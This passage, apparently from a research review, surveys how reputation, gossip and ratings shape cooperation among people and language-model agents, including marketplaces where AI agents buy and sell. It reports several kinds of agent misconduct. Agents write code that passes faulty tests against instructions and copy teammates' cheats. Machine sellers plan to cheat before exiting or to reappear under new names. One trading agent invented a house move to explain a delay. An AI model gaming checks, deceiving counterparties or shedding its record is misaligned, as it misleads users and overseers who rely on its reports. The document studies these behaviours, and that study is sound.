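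In the same example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for a report. Paying for reports is then the best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Users do better to adopt nothing below that range and to adopt everything without checking above it.

Cooperation tends to go in cycles. Good media make safety profitable, so most developers become safe and users stop paying for reports. Some developers then cut corners, which makes the reports valuable again. But if too few developers are safe at the start, users may give up on AI products before good media can have an effect. In one example, starting with 50% safe developers led to lasting cycles, but starting with 45% ended with no developers making safe products and no users adopting AI products.

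When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues halved the cost of safety and doubled the price of reports, 38.6% of more than a million starting points ended in the same collapse. Smaller simulated populations, in which people occasionally changed strategy at random, could escape it. Cooperation also failed when reports were too inaccurate, or when either reports or safety cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which uses a related model, likewise found that media investigations of developers can lead to safe products even when regulators are ineffective.

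Unlike in ordinary indirect reciprocity, only the developers have reputations. Nobody monitors the users, who adopt a safe product because it benefits them, not to reward its developer. The mechanism therefore demands less of people, who need only look after their own interests. However, it covers only dangers to users, so a product that is safe for them but harms others would still get a good report.

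The model also assumes that each user has a single source and that media make random errors but are not biased. Some people may instead ask a chatbot whether an AI product is safe, and the chatbot's maker may sell that product or compete with it.

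## Reputation among language-model agents

If players in a mixed population meet at random, about one encounter in 400 is between two machines when 5% of the players are machines, and one in four when half are. A scripted bot treats another machine's record as its programmer decided. Agents built on language models have no such script, so researchers have begun to test whether they reward each other's good conduct and whether a bad record or a punishment deters them.

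### Cooperation over generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. In each group, 12 agents running the same model played a donation game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units. A donor could give away any share of what it had, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice, and they were not told when the game would end.

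Donors saw what share the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, what share the receiver of that gift had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back, so they could check whether a stingy recipient had been stingy to someone who deserved it.

Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This process resembled the imitation step in an evolutionary model and ran for ten generations.

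Over five runs per model, only Claude showed a reliable rise in average cooperation, though two of its runs failed. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group must start above some threshold of giving for cooperation to rise, but five runs are too few to establish one. GPT-4o groups became slightly poorer over the generations in every run. By the tenth generation, one GPT-4o agent planned to open with a gift of 6%, compared with 62% for one Claude agent.

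When donors could see only the recipient's own last gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. The longer record may have helped agents recognise justified defection, or it may have shown them how generous the group was.

In another version, donors could give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. On average, Claude groups ended up richer with this option, Gemini groups much poorer and GPT-4o groups about the same. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in only 0.06%, or about four of 7,200, which is almost certainly too few to have made the Claude groups richer. The threat of punishment may have made them richer, as Makovi and colleagues suggest it did among people, but the runs varied so much that chance could also explain the difference.

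### Gossip between selfish agents

Those agents received accurate records automatically, but in the 2026 study *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents had to rely on gossip. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and it then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages before deciding whether to help. Pairs never met again, and each agent had instructions to care only about its own long-term payoff.

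The researchers first worked out that perfectly selfish players would never help in a game with a known last round, with or without gossip. Nobody would help in the last round, because no later donor could reward it. What players do in the second-to-last round then cannot affect what happens in the last, so nobody would help there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

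An endless game is different. Suppose donors help everyone except those whom somebody has reported for refusing, and recipients report honestly. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and they value each round's payoff at γ times that of the round before. A donor who keeps helping can then expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

while one who refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is worthwhile if γ ≥ c/b. This resembles Nowak and Sigmund's condition, with the player's patience in place of the chance of knowing a reputation.

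The argument shows only that gossip can sustain cooperation, because refusing is also the best reply if everyone expects refusals. Recipients also neither gain nor lose by lying, so the payoffs give them no reason to be honest.

The researchers then had eight models play what the instructions described as an endless game, with γ set to 0.99:

| Model | Type | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
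|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model. The three lowest figures with gossip are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points, because each model played only five runs.

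The reasoning models, which the researchers distinguish from ordinary chat models, behaved much as the theory predicts. They never helped without gossip, mostly refused to help in games with a known end even with gossip, and helped less when the instructions put less weight on the future. Some chat models often helped even when they could not gain from it. This made them more like people, since Harrell and Traeger's participants often gave to a person even when nobody was watching.

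The agents read in their instructions that messages would stay on a permanent public log and that other agents might act on them, so they did not have to discover for themselves that reputation mattered. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor per run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cooperation would last.

Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents abused it. The researchers added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents earned more than these two, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

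Replacing the messages with a bare 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared an understanding of which digit meant good. Several models did worse even with that understanding. Open-ended messages may help because agents also use them to explain what they expect of others. Reasoning models mostly criticised refusals, while chat models mostly commented on them neutrally.

Agents' statements about their own conduct are a less dependable guide. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of agents how a previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologise, and then had them choose their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but went on defecting even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated.

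In a second experiment, agents could add compensation to an apology. After one agent had defected on the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Claude or Mistral. Observers who restored an agent's good reputation because it apologised, or even because it offered compensation, would therefore misjudge some models.

### Learning from payoffs alone

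Language models may have learned about reputation from the human writing in their training data. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studied a learning program that did not use a language model and started with no built-in concept of a good reputation. The program could give any amount from 0 to 1, and after receiving help it rated the donor on the same scale.

Such a program has trouble working out which of its acts earned a reward, because a gift to one player changes what others think of it and therefore how they treat it several rounds later. Neto and colleagues' simulated robot faced a simpler version of this problem.

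Lin and colleagues' program uses public records to model how each other player gives and rates. It then calculates how a small change in its behaviour would alter their opinions, their later gifts and finally its earnings, and adjusts accordingly.

In the main test, the program played with one partner that never gave and another that gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were both high. It learned to give and rate selectively, and earned about 99% of what full cooperation would have brought. Standard learning algorithms ended up giving almost nothing to anyone, which avoided the immediate loss from helping but missed the later rewards.

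Pairs could meet repeatedly in that test, so direct reciprocity contributed to the result. When each pair met only once, the program earned 79% of the payoff from full cooperation, a lower figure but a better measure of indirect reciprocity. The program still used reputations to decide whether to give, but it rated everyone the same.

The other players never changed their strategies, so the experiment shows that a newcomer can learn to use an existing reputation system, not that a group of learners can invent one. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners developed cooperation from scratch only after researchers added an extra reward or agents with fixed strategies. Pires and Santos's simulated people likewise needed a few machines that always discriminated by reputation to develop cooperation.

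### When punishment backfires

Unlike people, the agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* contributed slightly less to a common pot when they could punish each other. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of small models. At three of the sizes, agents tended to punish those who had contributed more, and only the largest model clearly directed punishment at low contributors. Agents that were punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so retaliation does not explain the punishment of high contributors.

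The comparison with people is slightly uneven because, without punishment, people's contributions had fallen to about 3 of 20 tokens by the last round, while the agents were still contributing 8 to 16. Punishment therefore had less decline to prevent among the agents, though this does not explain why contributions fell.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a wider range of models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of what each agent had. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

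These results depend heavily on the model and the wording. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one of Bin Tareaf's models always cooperated less when the instructions merely listed the two actions in the opposite order, and its cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

Agents may also avoid punishment if they can. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free riders and a group that did not. Agents built on reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group that punished free riders and cooperated.

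### When a record spreads cheating

Others can use a public record to avoid an offender, but they can also learn from it what the offender did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this second effect, with 20,111 agents from six recent models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

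In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
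| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. The 34% is hard to interpret by itself, because 33% of agents in another experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work, though the instructions there mentioned that the system would accept code that passed the tests. But when Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected".

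This is weaker evidence about reputation than it may seem. Correct code failed the faulty test, so the automatic system rejected honest code too, and its label did not distinguish cheats from honest agents. Agents also could not refuse to work with a cheat, and those that cheated did not lose any later help. The note about the penalised teammate comes closest to showing a consequence for cheating, but about two-thirds of the agents that read it cheated anyway.

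Warnings from honest teammates, which are a kind of gossip, worked better when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did when the record labelled it as accepted. Two warnings worked better than one. In an experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after cheating first spread from that agent, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

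The habit of cheating seems to fade once agents can no longer see the example. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Some models were not affected. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) also found that peer influence differed widely between models. Among DeepSeek agents, 78% cheated when a peer was silent, 98% when the peer encouraged cheating and 45% when the peer urged honesty. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, whatever the peer wrote.

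### What changes when people join

None of these experiments put people and language-model agents in the same group, and in most of them every agent in a group used the same model. The agents are also poor substitutes for people. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. Simulations with these agents therefore cannot show how people would respond to gossip or punishment in a mixed population.

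Vaid's results cast doubt on one assumption in the evolutionary models. Pires and Santos's machines can shift a population to cooperation because they keep discriminating no matter what others do, but many of Vaid's agents abandoned an explicit rule after seeing one teammate break it. An agent built on a similar language model might adopt an uncooperative group's habits instead of changing them, so a designer who wants a fixed strategy may need a simple script or a model that resists bad examples.

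Selfish agents that cooperate with each other may also refuse to help people. The reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* helped only when gossip made it worthwhile. In Harrell and Traeger's experiment, helping a person raised a bot's chance of later help by only 31 percentage points, so a purely selfish agent with one human observer would gain by helping only if receiving help were worth more than about 3.2 times the cost of giving it. Among agents that reliably reward each other, it would gain whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. However, the agents in these experiments were selfish because they were instructed to be, and Wang and colleagues' fair agents show that other instructions can produce different behaviour.

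## Evidence from online marketplaces

People who buy from a stranger online usually pay first and hope that the goods arrive as described. Rating systems make this less risky. After each sale the buyer scores the seller, and the website shows everyone the average, so a seller's reputation is largely public. Ratings work like gossip on a much larger scale, because buyers can learn how a seller treated thousands of people they will never meet.

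Buying differs from giving in the donation game because someone who picks a well-rated seller may only want to receive what they pay for, not to reward the seller for treating others well. Evidence from marketplaces therefore mostly shows how people use a record to predict conduct, and this use seems to help machines most.

The evidence on human sellers includes field data from real markets. The evidence on machine sellers comes mostly from simulations, along with a few small trials that used real goods.

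### What a good record is worth

In a classic field experiment on eBay, published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established seller offer matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name. In a smaller companion experiment, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which a good reputation also increased sales.

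A premium of 8% deters cheating only if the seller expects to stay in business. A seller who charges $100 might save $40 by sending something worse than she advertised. If cheating once costs her the whole premium of $8 a sale, honesty pays only if she expects more than five further sales. If a single bad rating costs less than the whole premium, as the companion experiment suggests it might, she needs to expect even more. Nowak and Sigmund's players needed enough further rounds for the same reason.

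### Talk and scores

Online traders still use gossip alongside ratings. *Governing the Agora* (Macanovic, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2026) combines sales records, reputation scores and forum text from two large online markets for illegal goods, where traders are anonymous. When people suspected a reputable seller of fraud, forum discussions among traders and administrators resolved the matter faster than the scores did.

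One likely reason is that a seller's average rating changes slowly once she has many ratings. If a seller with 500 ratings averaging 4.9 stars cheats ten buyers in a row and each leaves one star, her average is still above 4.8. A forum post can describe what happened that day, and other victims can confirm it. Administrators also took part in these discussions, so some of the speed may come from their power to investigate and act.

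Gallo and colleagues wanted to know how police could disrupt such markets, so they ran an experiment to find out what a market depends on. Their 392 participants, recruited online, traded for 20 rounds in groups of three sellers and four buyers. A high-quality good cost 50 points to make and was worth 150 to a buyer, while a regular one cost 10 and was worth 30. Sellers could advertise one type and send the other. Buyers saw each seller's average rating and last three ratings, and gave a score from 1 to 5 after delivery.

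In some groups, the software replaced about one rating in five with a different one chosen at random. In others, it withheld about one delivery in five without telling the buyer why. A third set of groups had both problems, and the rest had neither.

False ratings had no effect on efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved. Lost deliveries cut efficiency by 70%, and both problems together cut it by 76%. When only deliveries went missing, sellers' earnings fell by 63%, while buyers' earnings did not change. The drop in efficiency remained significant after the researchers allowed for the value of the missing goods, because buyers increasingly chose to buy nothing.

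Gallo and colleagues suggest that false ratings did little harm because buyers relied on their own experience. In every version of the market, buyers tended to return to the seller they had just bought from, which is direct rather than indirect reciprocity. The errors were also random. If an error was equally likely to produce any of the other four scores, a seller who always deserved five stars would average 4.5, and one who always deserved one star would average 1.5. The gap between them would shrink from four stars to three, but the better seller would still have the higher rating.

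A lost delivery is more damaging because the buyer's complaint is sincere. She received nothing and cannot know that the seller was not to blame. The seller is like a donor who means to help and fails. Sellers with one sale in a round had a 20% chance of losing it, while those with two had only a 4% chance of losing both. The busier sellers usually had at least one satisfied customer, and the largest seller's market share rose from 41% to 59%. A machine that sometimes fails to deliver for technical reasons could lose its reputation in the same way, even if its designers programmed it honestly.

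The result on false ratings may not apply to larger markets. Four buyers can easily remember three sellers, but most buyers on a large website have never dealt with the seller before. Each version of the experiment also had only 14 groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. Gallo and colleagues propose testing attacks aimed at the highest-rated sellers, which might do more damage than random ones.

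Field reports from Bangladesh suggest that targeted attacks can hurt sellers. *Bonik Somiti* (2026) surveyed people who sell informally online, and 36 of them reported that buyers had manipulated their reputations, for example with false reports or coordinated attacks. One seller told a buyer that her products came from outside Dhaka, which the buyer took to mean imported from abroad. The dispute grew into a coordinated attack that reduced her page's reach. These are the sellers' own accounts, but they describe a danger that the experiment left out. A platform may show a page to fewer people once users start reporting it.

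### How buying agents use ratings

Buyers can increasingly send an AI agent to shop for them. If many do, the value of a seller's record will depend on how those agents use it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out how agents weigh ratings against other information. Each page showed eight versions of a product such as toothpaste or a desk lamp, based on real Amazon listings. The researchers told the agent to choose a good one for a typical person.

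The researchers generated 500 random variations of the page for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because these changes were random, the researchers could tell which ones caused an agent to choose a product more or less often. They tested three models, all since replaced by newer ones.

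If an agent would otherwise have chosen a product 10% of the time, adding a tenth of a star to its rating raised this to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-4.1.

The same data show how much a seller could raise the price after such an improvement without losing sales. In the fitted model, a product's appeal rises by β_r for each star and falls by β_p for each unit increase in the logarithm of its price. An extra tenth of a star therefore makes up for multiplying the price by

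e^(0.1 × β_r/β_p).

For GPT-4.1, β_r is 8.3 and β_p is 1.612, so the seller could charge 1.67 times as much. The same calculation for other changes gives:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a star more | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |

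These figures are far above the 8% that Resnick and colleagues measured on eBay, but the two are hard to compare because the mock shop's ratings were for products rather than sellers, and the researchers did not test human shoppers. The figures also average over pages whose listings differed in many ways. In a separate test where the listings were identical except that one had an extra tenth of a star, GPT-4.1 chose that listing about 85% of the time, whereas the fitted model would predict only about 25%. A small advantage in ratings evidently affects choices much more when nothing else distinguishes the products.

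Even then, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product in 29% of these tests, and the older GPT-4o failed in 72%. An honest seller with a slightly better record could therefore lose sales to a worse one.

Position on the page often affected the agents' choices more than customer ratings did. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top increased its chance of being chosen more than an extra tenth of a star did. Telling agents to ignore position did not remove the effect. Different models favored different columns, so no single position was best for all of them. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview version to the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

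The "Overall Pick" badge resembles a verdict from a central authority, since the platform awards it and every buyer sees it. The badge raised a product's chance of being chosen about as much as an extra 0.1 stars would for GPT-4.1, 0.2 for Claude and 0.35 for Gemini. A platform could override a small difference in customers' ratings by awarding the badge. The "Sponsored" badge slightly reduced that chance, as if agents discounted paid promotion.

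Sellers can also appeal to agents without improving their products. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description and told it not to invent features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 24 points.

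*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which studies how sellers' wording sways AI shoppers, describes similar results from a test called ABxLab. Changes in price, ratings, order and wording shifted several agents' choices by large and predictable amounts. The paper also cites a problem with measuring preferences by changing prices. When a description leaves out details, a language model may infer them from the price and assume, for example, that a cheap product is a poor one. Showing all the competing prices, as the mock shop did, should reduce this problem.

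### Reputations that agents bring with them

A language model may also be biased for or against a company before it sees any ratings. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models compare sources of news, research and products. To isolate the effect of a name, the researchers attached different names to equivalent information and asked the models to choose.

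Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly had similar ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same web text. Names influenced choices of news more than choices of shopping websites, but the effect was still clear for shops. Models chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

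This works much like hearsay, because the model passes on an impression formed from other people's writing. Relying on that impression can be sensible, as the Best Buy example shows. But a new business has no such reputation, and many buyers' agents could share the same prejudice against a business with an undeserved bad name.

Buyers have some control over which sellers the models prefer. In a case study with real Amazon sellers, simple instructions changed these preferences, but telling the models to disregard their preferences for particular sources mostly failed.

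The models were also inconsistent about credentials. They could react differently to "established in" a given year than to the equivalent number of "years old". One small model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit the way models recognise names, since a similar-looking false name might be trusted as if it were the real one.

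### When the first offer wins

The agents in the mock shop saw all their options at once, but those in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, had to search and negotiate. The researchers simulated markets in which agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for restaurants or building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price, and a purchase that left out any of them was worth nothing.

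When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices even worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The most serious problem was that the models chose too hastily. When several businesses made equally good offers, every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, and some never chose any other. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues report that the first offer typically had a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

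Buyers who take the first acceptable offer could undermine reputation, because a business then gains more by answering quickly than by treating customers well. The simulated markets had no ratings, and agents had no memory of earlier trades, so the study does not show whether they would wait for a better-rated seller. But the agents could have compared prices, and they often took the first offer without doing so.

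### Invented reviews

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, and others invented customer reviews and claimed tens of thousands of satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted such claims. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more.

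The stronger models may have ignored these invented reviews because they appeared in the businesses' own advertising, where a careful reader would expect exaggeration. False reviews placed among genuine ones, under plausible customer names, would be a harder test.

Language models make such reviews much cheaper to write, and agents that respond strongly to ratings give sellers a reason to use them. Suppose a product's genuine average is t and its seller wants to raise it to T by adding false five-star reviews. The false reviews must make up a share

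f = (T − t)/(5 − t)

of the total. To go from 4.4 stars to 4.5, this share is one-sixth, so a product with 100 genuine reviews needs 20 false ones. Allouah and colleagues' results suggest that this tenth of a star could raise sales to AI shoppers by half or more for a product that starts with a 10% share. The extra reviews would help too, because agents preferred products with more of them.

The share of false reviews in this example is smaller than in Gallo and colleagues' experiment, where a fifth of ratings were wrong, but here every error favours the same seller. If all sellers had the same share of false reviews in their favour, the differences between their averages would shrink by one-sixth and buyers would learn a little less from them. The harm is greater when only dishonest sellers have false reviews, because they can then overtake honest ones.

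The calculation shows only why sellers might be tempted to use machine-written reviews. None of the studies described here measures how many reviews machines now write, how often buyers or websites recognise them, or how much less informative ratings have become as a result.

### Sellers that are machines

A machine can also be the one that earns the ratings. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which buyers rated sellers built on language models. The researchers looked for signs that the sellers intended to exploit five known weaknesses of rating systems:

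| Way to exploit the ratings | How often the researchers detected the intention |
|---|---|
| Cheat just before leaving, when bad ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Drop a bad record and return under a new name | 63% |
| Cheat at the start, before there are ratings to go by | 43% |
| Earn good ratings on cheap goods, then cheat on expensive ones | 23% |
| Cheat repeatedly before bad ratings arrive | 16% |

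The most common plan follows the logic of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, in which purely selfish players have no reason to help in the last round. Returning under a new name is a more practical concern, because a machine can change its identity more easily than a shopkeeper. These figures come from only five runs and describe what sellers intended rather than how much they cheated.

In another version, sellers also had to guarantee their promises with money held in escrow, and the surge of deceptive reasoning near the end disappeared. A guarantee still works in the last round because a seller who cheats loses money immediately, whereas a bad rating hurts only a seller with future customers. Shahidi and Rusak argue that AI agents will make it cheaper to enforce contracts and check identities. If so, markets run by machines might rely more on guarantees and less on reputation than markets run by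 people.

Ratings can also fail because a machine does not connect a bad rating with the action that caused it, as could happen to Neto and colleagues' simulated robot. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simple remedy for language-model merchants. When a merchant's reputation falls, the system adds a note to its instructions that its reputation and sales have dropped, that its latest change to the listing caused the drop, and that it should reverse that change. In one version the note stays permanently after the first drop, so that the merchant does not return to the behavior that lowered its reputation once that reputation recovers.

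Few human shopkeepers would need such a reminder. The remedy also assumes that the latest change caused the fall in reputation. If the merchant's reputation fell because a delivery went missing, as in Gallo and colleagues' experiment, the note would prompt it to undo a change that may have been harmless.

### Agents that traded real goods

A few trials have moved beyond simulation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees listed personal belongings they wanted to sell and things they might like to buy. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes. Agents built on Claude then advertised, bargained and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking with anyone. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

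Anthropic describes no ratings in this market, and the agents started without records. The participants' own reputations still mattered. One told Claude that he wanted to come across as nice rather than as a haggler, because he would be trading with coworkers. Anyone who brought a broken item instead of the promised one would have had to face a colleague. The trial therefore shows that agents can trade for people who already have reasons to trust each other, but it doesn't show that agents could win the trust of strangers.

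Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in which no goods were exchanged. In two of the four versions, each participant had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents charged $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents did. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12.

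Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated deals 4.05 on average with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This is a problem for any scheme in which people rate the agents that work for them. A rating is useful only if customers can tell good service from bad, and these customers mostly could not. If they had rated the two models, the scores would probably have been almost the same. To rate an agent fairly, customers also need to know what a better agent would have achieved, which they usually don't see.

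One agent also invented facts. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it explained a delay by making up a recent move to a new home. Nobody seems to have minded, and the outing took place. In a market of strangers, an agent that did this could draw complaints against its owner for claims the owner never made.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then bargained over who would get which book. To test how well an agent's picture of its owner's preferences matched the owner's own, Anthropic asked both to rank ten books. Agent and owner agreed on which of two books ranked higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

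The agents traded well, but the results fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. As in Project Deal, bad results could come from a misunderstanding between agent and owner, and a record of how the agent treats other traders would not show such a misunderstanding.

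In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude managed a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first it lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Customers might have rated it highly for its generosity, but those ratings would not have measured its ability to run a business.

All three trials took place among the staff of the company that makes Claude. No machine in this section earned ratings from ordinary customers over a long period, so the value of a good record to a machine seller remains unmeasured here. To measure it with Resnick and colleagues' design, an AI seller and a human seller could each offer matched goods under an established account and a new one, with the AI's accounts clearly labelled as a machine's. If buyers paid a smaller premium for the machine's record than for the human's, the discount that Harrell and Traeger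 found in their token games would extend to real trade.

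## Keeping a record attached to a machine that can be copied or replaced

A bad rating reduces a seller's future sales only if buyers recognise the seller. Some of the machine sellers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* planned to drop a bad record and return under a new name. If that works, buyers cannot know what the seller did before, so q in Nowak and Sigmund's condition falls to zero. Honest agents need a lasting identity too. *Synergy* (2026), a design for a general-purpose agent, points out that without one an agent starts every encounter as a stranger.

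### What a record could follow

Suppose Carla hires a firm to sell her old laptop. The firm's agent, which runs on another company's language model, tells Ben that the laptop works, and it doesn't. Ben leaves a bad rating. The firm then moves the agent to a newer version of the model and opens a new account under a new name. Whether Ben's rating still matters depends on what it was attached to:

| Record attached to | After the update and the new name | Who bears the cost |
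|---|---|---|
| The running instance (one copy of the program at work) | The record ends with the instance | Nobody |
| The model version | The record stays with the old version | The developer, and honest firms still using that version |
| The operator's account | The record survives the update but not the new account | The firm, until it opens a new account |
| The person the agent acts for | The record survives both | Carla, who may have known nothing about the lie |

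None of these works for every purpose. A record attached to Carla would not warn the firm's next customer, and one attached to the model version would penalize firms that did nothing wrong, much as people already blame all machines for the faults of one.

An agent's boundaries are also hard to draw. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe agents that start many copies of themselves for one task, work closely with other companies' models, or have their parts replaced until nothing of the original remains. If someone copies an agent with an excellent record, the original and the copy both have some claim to it.

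*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Ben could then see that the firm was the same but the model was new, and decide how much of the old record still applied. An update can justify discounting old evidence, since the new version may behave better or worse.

### Why free names are costly for honest newcomers

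The problem is older than AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities where anyone could freely take a new name. In their model, players meet at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the earlier example: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

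If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who has just cheated, and everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, one can cheat for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, take a new name and be treated like any other newcomer. Established players can prevent this by making an old name worth more than a new one. To do so, they sometimes defect against newcomers, while newcomers cooperate with them.

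Let d be the probability that an established player does this. In the next round, a player who keeps her name can expect 1 + αd, because she sometimes meets a newcomer and exploits him. A player with a new name can expect 1 − 2(1 − α)d. The kept record is therefore worth (2 − α)d, but only if the player stays for another round, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating gains 1 immediately, so honesty pays if

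(1 − α)(2 − α)d ≥ 1.

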